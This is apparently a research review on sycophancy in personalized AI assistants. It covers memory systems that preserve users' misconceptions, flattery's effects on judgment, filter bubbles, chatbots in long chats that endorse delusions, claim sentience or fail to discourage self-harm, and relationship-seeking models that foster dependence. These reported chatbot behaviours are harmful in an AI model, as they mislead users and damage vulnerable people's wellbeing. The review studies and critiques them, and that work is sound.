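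Kelley and Riedl found that when a user insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, the models gave in because of the insistence, and a profile did not systematically make them give in more often. Over ten rounds of argument with one model, a profile alone also made no significant difference. Objections based on the user's supposed personal experience made the model abandon its position more often, and made it side more often with what the user wanted now at the expense of the user's own long-term goal.

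The advice result is encouraging, but a model can challenge a user and still advise them badly. Kelley and Riedl found that the models often reframed a problem in terms of the user's traits, which were random. If a model tells Mara that she quarrels with her sister because she scores low on agreeableness, it challenges her framing but may be wrong.

The three studies disagree about blame. Memory profiles made several of Jain and colleagues' models stop finding fault, while Kelley and Riedl's personas did not change how models assigned blame. Apart from the different models, there are two likely reasons. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl did not. Kelley and Riedl's personas were also unrelated to the question, like the mismatched profiles that had little effect in the Meta test. An unrelated profile with no instruction to personalize may mostly change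 the tone, while a profile that fits the claim or comes with such an instruction may change the verdict. None of the three studies varied both the profile's relevance and the instruction, so this is a guess.

### Memories that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Researchers wrote the profiles in most of these tests. In a product, software has to extract them from conversation, and it can do this badly. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated 598 conversations in which a user voices a plausible misconception to an assistant. They then put a related question to a model, with either the full conversation in the prompt or only what a commercial memory system had saved from it. Their measure is

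Sycophancy = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

where y is the model's answer, y* is the wrong answer that the misconception leads to, y⁰ is the model's answer with no context, and ŷ is the correct answer. In words, it is the share of questions the model would have got right on which it switches to the user's mistake.

| What GPT-5.2 had in its prompt | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
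| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Five models showed the same pattern. Bensal and colleagues trace it mainly to the extraction step, which saves snippets of what the user said and discards the context that corrected it. They tested this by changing the assistant's behavior in the original conversation. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had argued against it, so Mem0 had kept almost nothing of the objections. Zep kept more of them, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. But when the user admitted the error, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

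These systems can store a correction if the user makes it. But if Mara says that antibiotics cured her flu, reads an explanation of why they didn't, and changes the subject, the memory may record only that she believes in antibiotics, and the explanation would be of no use the next time she fell ill.

The figures for moral questions are less clear evidence of error than those for science and medicine, where the rates stayed below 4% in GPT-5.2. In the moral questions, the "misconception" is a norm that would justify doing something wrong. Although the source dataset excluded controversial norms, following a norm that a user has stated is still closer to respecting their values than agreeing with their false claim about a virus.

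When the user had been right and the model wrong, the stored memories also corrected the model on 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. Memory seems to add weight to whatever the user said, true or false, so turning it off would also remove these corrections. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off in a test of seven memory systems. They often increased sycophancy where objective evidence should have settled the matter, but on tasks where personal facts were relevant, a system called A-Mem raised one small model's accuracy from 46% to 55%.

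### How much people reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people giving feedback prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and training passes it on to the assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the first step by grading three collections of human choices between answers: HH-RLHF, from crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries.

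| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is real but weak, and it was often strongest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was the right response. It also depends on who is choosing. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whereas in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This was an audit of the choices, and the researchers did not train models on them. (In a separate experiment, they showed that sycophancy can also enter through the written criteria of an AI judge.)

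A weak average preference for validation is less reassuring for personalized systems than for general ones, because a personal reward model would learn Mara's taste for praise however few other people share it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not estimate how much individuals differ, but they found a stronger preference for validation in conversations where the user showed little openness to disagreement. In the Meta test, models with no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from such users, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to correction. A system that learned from each user's choices might widen that difference.

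Naveed and Fain studied what people reward in live use. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one left at its default, and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pushing for a false answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one for feedback on their emails.

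People in the discussions rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version beat the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The emails were about equally good in all four groups. Naveed and Fain warn that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its honesty.

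Obvious flattery can backfire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious also tended to trust it less, though the correlation was weak. Uncritical agreement had no significant link with trust, and people who noticed it tended to find the chatbot more empathetic. Developers who train on approval may therefore remove the fawning but leave the uncritical agreement.

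### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known study of the consequences in *Science* in March 2026. They first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 forum disputes where voters had blamed the writer, and in 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user 48% more than human respondents did. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This is probably an average of these gaps in percentage points, because a relative increase over the forum voters' 0% would be undefined.

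Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it was labeled as written by a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

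| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair here means apologizing, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The live chat came closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for repair. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

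People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more inclined to come back. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgment. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest", although it had mostly repeated their side of the story.

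The main weakness of the experiments is the lack of a neutral condition, which Cheng and colleagues left out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Every participant got either endorsement or disapproval, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them more contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI for comparison. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The two studies measured different things, since people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. Still, the effect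 of flattery alone is probably smaller than the numbers in the table.

### Whether people are served by what they prefer

For many preferences, an assistant serves users by giving them the answers they prefer. If Mara likes short answers, her choice of a short one is nearly all the evidence anyone needs that it serves her, because she can see what she is getting. But when she asks whether she treated her sister badly, she is asking because she doesn't know, so she is poorly placed to judge which answer is better.

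The live chat experiment randomly chose who talked to the flattering chatbot, so the two groups should have been about equally in the right in their conflicts, on average. Yet the flattered group felt considerably more in the right. At least one group's verdicts must therefore have depended more on the chatbot than on the conflict. The flattered group also rated its chatbot higher for quality, so those ratings cannot have been a good measure of accuracy.

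A defender of flattery could reply that comfort, like accuracy, has value and that adults may choose it. The evidence partly supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than those who preferred another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

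The comfort was also short-lived. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either talk to one of these AIs about personal matters over three weeks or use none. Those with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and better after each session. But by the end, their emotional well-being was not measurably different from that of people with the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though this measure was exploratory.

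The objection that Cheng and colleagues assume repair is good for people is harder to answer. Forum voters had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the disputes in the live chats, and some of those participants may have been right to stand firm. Someone who apologizes too readily to a bullying partner could even benefit from being a little less willing to repair the relationship. But a chatbot that sides with everyone does not help distinguish that person from the bully.

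The published replies address a different point, the choice of human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter printed in *Science* in July 2026, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link and called sycophancy a predictable result of training on user preference. But Meng added that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*), so strangers on a forum may be a poor guide to how people respond face to face. A friend of Mara's, for example, might well take her side too.

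In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They defended their own baseline by arguing that users often see AI as neutral, and they reported similar results with paid crowdworkers as the baseline. This defence seems fair for advice. Mara knows her friend is on her side and can discount the friend's verdict, but she has less reason to discount the verdict of an assistant she thinks is impartial.

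Meng also worried that a less sycophantic assistant would seem less empathetic and so less useful. The experiment that varied the tone is somewhat reassuring, because a warm reply influenced people's judgments no more than a machine-like one. Their judgments changed depending on whether the reply endorsed them. An assistant could therefore give Mara an honest review in a friendly voice, which accommodates her wish for approval without adopting it. Building such an assistant may be harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

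## Extreme and false beliefs

A friendly tone may satisfy much of Mara's wish for praise, but it doesn't address her belief that antibiotics cure the flu. An assistant can do three things with a belief like this. It can know that she holds it and use that to work out what she is asking and what she needs to hear. It can explain how things look to someone who holds the belief, while making clear whose view it is. Or it can assert the belief, either by stating it as true or giving advice that makes sense only if it is true.

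An assistant can accommodate a user's belief by knowing it and explaining things from within it, but it adopts the belief if it asserts it. If Mara asks why she felt better after her last prescription, an assistant that knows she believes antibiotics work against the flu can start with the most likely reason, that most people recover from the flu without them. It can also explain why the pills seem to work when someone starts them just before the illness fades.

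### Four harder cases

Mara's case is easy because her question has a settled medical answer. Suppose instead that a devout Muslim with diabetes plans to fast during Ramadan. An assistant that knows this can bring up blood sugar and suggest seeing a doctor before the month begins. It can also explain the exemption for people who are ill as Islamic teaching presents it. It doesn't need to assert or deny that God commanded the fast, and the medical facts are the same as for anyone else.

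An automatic filter for false beliefs could easily go wrong with a religious user. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) count a message as endorsing a delusion if it shows apparent belief in something impossible or "highly implausible relative to shared reality". They warn that religious statements may be especially easy to misclassify, and their human raters agreed only moderately about users' messages. An assistant that declined every belief fitting this definition might treat ordinary prayer as delusional.

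A user who wants to abolish all prisons holds an extreme view, but it is largely about values, so no experiment could show it to be simply false. The assistant can explain the case as abolitionists would and help him write a speech in his own voice. But whether closing prisons would reduce crime is an empirical question, and his politics should not change the assistant's answer.

An assistant can more easily slip from explaining a conspiracy theory into asserting it when the user believes the theory. If a user thinks the Moon landings were a hoax and asks which studio filmed them, an assistant that simply names a studio accepts her premise. It can instead report what believers claim. If it knows that the waving flag convinced her, it can also explain why the flag moved.

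The scientist with a minority view most needs an assistant that will reason as if her belief were true. A palaeontologist who thinks that volcanoes, not an asteroid, killed the dinosaurs may be wrong, but working out what her hypothesis predicts is her job, and an assistant that refused to work from it would be useless to her. The assistant can reason from the hypothesis at length, provided that it keeps raising the findings that count against it. It should not assert that the hypothesis is true, because that would mislead her about the state of the evidence.

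### The filter-bubble hypothesis

The fear that personalization feeds people their own beliefs is older than chatbots. The activist Eli Pariser popularized it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". More narrowly, a filter bubble is personalized information that mostly fits what a person already believes. In WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser described two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got information about the spill and the other got stock tips. He objected that filters show people what they are likely to click on, which may not be what they need to know.

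The hypothesis combines several claims, including that people mostly see material they agree with, that algorithms rather than people's own choices cause this, and that this material makes their beliefs more extreme.

Reasonable evidence suggests that people see a lot of material that fits their views. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. But only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

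Responsibility is harder to assign, because people choose their own friends and the pages they follow. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes conflicting studies of YouTube's recommendations. One found a filter bubble that was strongest for right-leaning users. Another, covering 800 political channels, found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos over radical ones.

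### Experiments on real feeds

Academics working with Meta directly tested whether congenial feeds change beliefs by altering real feeds around the 2020 US election and surveying the users. They published the results in 2023. In one experiment, Nyhan and colleagues ranked content from like-minded sources lower for some of 23,377 consenting Facebook users from late September to late December. Such content made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and they also saw less uncivil language. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

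Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months. Removing reshared posts had no effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

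These results are limited because three months is short compared with years of use, and because turning a filter down may not undo the effects of turning it up. Later work on X, formerly Twitter, supports the second concern. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* puts the sample at nearly 5,000. Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Nature Asia reports that people on the algorithmic feed also became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed would still show those activists' posts, which may be why the shift did not reverse.

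So a feed algorithm can change political opinions. X's algorithm moved average opinion in one direction, whereas a filter bubble would be expected to push liberals and conservatives apart. The algorithm also had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other political side).

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. They used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving these posts up the feed increased users' dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. However, the experiment varied how hostile the content was, not how well it fitted the user's views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the hypothesis in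 *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They used YouTube recommendations and found little polarization.

None of these experiments clearly showed that fitting a feed to people's views made those views more extreme, so the evidence is weak for the part of the filter bubble claim that matters most here. Experiments of this length and kind would probably miss effects that build up over years or occur in a small minority of users, so such effects remain possible.

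### A simulation of rankings that favour the extremes

There is better evidence that personalization can change what people click on. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, simulated a list of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. Users arrive one at a time. Each clicks on one article and may then like or share it. The chance of a click follows

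P(click) ∝ β^(10 − rank) · C

where β measures how much people favour the top of the list and C is how often users with this user's politics choose articles of that political position. After each click, the article's popularity rises by

(1 + η·h) · (1 − λ·o)

h is 1 if the user also liked or shared the article and 0 if not. o is 0 in the ranking that the user's own group (left, centre or right) sees and 1 in the other groups' rankings. The platform chooses η, the reward for engagement, and λ, the degree of personalization. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same ranking, and at λ = 1 each group's ranking ignores everyone outside the group.

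D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated the behaviour using data from 432 real people. They estimated β at 1.09, which means the top article is about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one, other things being equal. People preferred articles from their own political side. Those at the extremes said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

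This last difference causes the result. At η = 100, an extreme user's click adds about 50 points on average, while a more moderate user's click adds 31 to 41. The extra points move extreme articles up the list, where less extreme users on the same side see and click on them too. In the simulations, consumption of extreme content and the gap between left and right both rose steadily with η and with λ.

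D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran the loop with 1,534 people, comparing a shared ranking based on clicks alone with a fully personalized one at η = 100. With the personalized ranking, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrist articles ranked highest in the shared ranking, with an average position of 2.4, but fell to 3.9 for the left and 5.5 for the right. People in the centre did not change significantly.

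These results have several limitations. The simulated users' views never change, so the model can't show effects on belief, and the human experiment measured only clicks. Everyone has to click on a political article, whereas most of a real feed isn't political. The label "extreme" describes the news outlet, not the individual article. The human experiment changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The model predicts weaker amplification where extreme users are no more active than others.

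### From a feed to a conversation

A feed selects from what other people have written and usually shows who wrote it. An assistant writes the answer itself, in reply to what the user has just said, so it can fit a claim to the user more closely than a feed can. Some of Jain and colleagues' models, for example, explained policies from a position close to a student's own politics. A political conversation is also about politics throughout, unlike a Facebook feed. But an assistant can also dispute what the user says. It can tell the palaeontologist which rock layers are a problem for her theory, while a feed can only show her the right article, which she may not open.

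In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people made more one-sided queries when they searched by conversing with a language model than when they used conventional web search. The bias grew when the model's answers contained an opinion that reinforced their own. Some of the one-sidedness therefore came from the users' questions, before any system had adapted to them.

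One concern is that an assistant could use what it knows about a user to persuade them more effectively. The evidence for this is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Akbulut and colleagues, tailored political arguments to people's demographic data or initial attitudes, using prompts, fine-tuning and personalized reward models. Tailoring had a small effect compared with the model's size, its later training or the rhetorical strategy in its prompt. But an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones in areas including marketing, health and politics.

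The finding by Hackenburg and colleagues is good news about manipulation but is less informative about beliefs an assistant adopts from a user. A persuasion experiment measures how far an argument shifts someone's view. If an assistant agrees with Mara about antibiotics, her view doesn't shift. The harm is that she keeps a belief she might have dropped, and perhaps holds it with more confidence.

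### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious harm of this kind appears in conversations where a chatbot has supported a delusion for weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or a family member's, had suffered psychological harm. Many came from a support group. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages with 28 codes, such as "endorses a delusion". In a test sample, its labels matched the human annotators' majority label 77.9% of the time.

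Around half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied or claimed to be sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some marker of sycophancy, but that figure overstates how often the chatbots flattered users, because even summarizing what the user had said counted as a marker.

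One participant began writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Writing a story is a harmless way to speak as if a belief were true, but here it turned into asserting the belief. Others developed theories at length, much as the palaeontologist might, but their chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against those theories.

Logs like these leave open whether the chatbot feeds the delusion or only echoes it. Mehta and colleagues addressed this with a statistical model of 19 such users' logs. In the model, a message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so too, and the effect fades with each turn. They estimated the strength and duration of the effect for each direction of influence:

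| Direction of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer, and leaving it out made the model fit the logs significantly worse. The largest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, so an assistant needs to be able to retract an endorsement as well as avoid making one. Memory could make retracting harder if it carried an earlier endorsement into a new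 conversation.

### How agreement can mislead a rational user

It is tempting to suppose that only irrational people would fall for this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model in which the user reasons perfectly. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each round of conversation goes as follows:

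1. She states one of the two claims as her opinion, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and invents it if necessary.
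4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. If she gets twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, she becomes over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but half of the users spiralled when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one answer out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

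Banning invented facts helped but did not solve the problem. In the model, when the user states the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts can support it unless both facts it can choose from point the other way, which happens 36% of the time. It therefore supports the false claim in 64% of those cases, although only 40% of the facts do. By the same arithmetic, once the user is about 71% sure of the false claim, a chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact will on average make her more sure.

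The distinction between knowing, explaining and asserting does not cover the truthful sycophant, which never asserts anything false but chooses which truths to tell the user based on what she believes. If an assistant told Mara only about patients who recovered while taking antibiotics, it would be adopting her belief without stating it.

Warning the user also helped only partly. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often. But when 10% to 50% of its answers were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she usually noticed the sycophancy. The bias was harder for her to detect when the chatbot was both truthful and sycophantic.

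Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist delusion. That seems too strong, because this simulated user has no other source of information and discusses a single question for up to 100 rounds. A real person may reason less well but can ask someone else, get bored or refuse to change their mind. The model shows that agreement alone can produce a delusion under these conditions, but not how often this happens in practice.

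### Newer models on the same conversations

Most of the logs came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had other models write the next reply in each. The four behaviours it classes as delusional, including endorsing a delusion and claiming sentience, had an average rate of 86.2% in the original conversations and 15.6% with GPT-5.4.

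Part of that drop is an artefact, because the researchers chose stretches where the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same stretches, its rate was only 50.3%. The fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Not all models improved, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

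Chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added to the prompt. In GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points, even after allowing for what the chatbot had already said. Testing an assistant on a single question about a false belief will therefore underestimate the risk for someone who has been discussing that belief for weeks.

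### What the cases can show about frequency and cause

In the logs, widely used chatbots endorsed delusions at length, but we can't tell from them how common this is. The participants had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without apparent delusions, so delusions appear in all 19 because of how they chose the sample. Other counts don't give a rate either. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organization, but nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people used chatbots just as heavily without harm. Even a very low rate could matter. For example, a hypothetical rate of 0.1% would mean a million cases among a billion users.

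It is no easier to establish whether chatbots cause delusions. People had delusions about radio and television without those technologies necessarily causing them, and the early stages of an illness might lead someone to seek out a chatbot. In Mehta and colleagues' model, a chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, as one would expect if the chatbot were influencing the user. But something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could affect both the chatbot's messages and the user's. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

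Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit filed in San Francisco by a California man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that, for lack of safeguards, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Chat logs could confirm whether ChatGPT wrote what he says it wrote. But bipolar disorder can cause delusions in people who have never used a chatbot, so the logs alone could not establish how his illness would have developed without ChatGPT.

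## Harmful habits and emotional dependence

People's habits can harm them as much as their beliefs. A harmful habit is a repeated behavior that harms the person and that they may not want to have. Suppose Mara talks to her assistant until two in the morning on most nights and is tired at work the next day. She has never asked for this and would not put it in her profile, but it is easy to find in the logs. An assistant that adopted the habit as a preference would become livelier around midnight.

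### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it or keep it going. The two usually go together, as when people return to a café whose coffee they enjoy. But people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less. Drug abuse and gambling are severe examples, and heavy phone use is a milder one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

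Behaviour is mostly evidence of what people want, which may differ from what they enjoy. If Mara opens the app every night, something drew her back, but she may not have enjoyed it. Suppose her sessions grow from 20 minutes to 90 over a month, while the pleasure she would report falls from 8 out of 10 to 5. A system trained on session length would score the month as a success. One trained on her ratings would detect the decline, but not how tired she was the next morning. Neither measure captures reflective endorsement, the approval she would give to the habit after informed, calm thought.

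A reward for time spent would pick up her late nights even if most other users had the same habit.

### Four weeks with a model that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI's behaviour can make wanting and liking diverge. They varied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure. To control its strength, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behaviour), 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to openly affectionate.

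A written instruction would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved models given written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK census, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own lives or UK policy, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered the final questions roughly a month later.

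In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-seeking versions less engaging, and the other half from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. People rated the two almost equally helpful.

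Separation distress rose over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking people each week how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the conversations were over. Relationship-seeking versions raised it by 6 points on average. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. People who had used those versions also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no significant effect on this a month later. Yet people felt less understood by the model from week to week, and the decline was fastest with the warmer versions.

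The distress figures call for caution because they come from one question and rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the model and a paid daily task. The trial also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it once. But the two groups came from separate studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. The relationship-seeking versions also did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones.

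Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5, and the most affectionate version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of about 0.28, and scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Ordinary assistants were therefore already approaching the level of warmth that attracts people most.

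After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing. It slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank with repetition. People who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that this gap arose because the policy conversations did some good, not because the personal ones did harm.

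Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some people would probably show this pattern by chance, because both trends are noisy, so the difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were personal as well, it was one more for every 11.

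However, the steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of multipliers than the trial used, so people may have been responding partly to flattery.

For personalization, the timing of these ratings matters most, because developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction, when relationship-seeking is most attractive. A personal reward estimated from Mara's first ten choices would reflect her taste for warmth at its peak, and the assistant would stay just as warm after she had begun to tire of it.

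### The small effect of remembering the user

In the same trial, some participants used a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among the other participants, but did not find it significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking | Effect of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 points | No significant effect |
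| Likeable | +5.4 points | No significant effect |
| Helpful | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 points | +3.0 points |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The points are on scales of 0 to 100, and the first three rows are averages over the month. Memory did make the model seem a little more like a friend and AI seem a little more conscious. A likely reason for memory's small effect is that warmth alone can make people feel known. Among people whose model had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalized.

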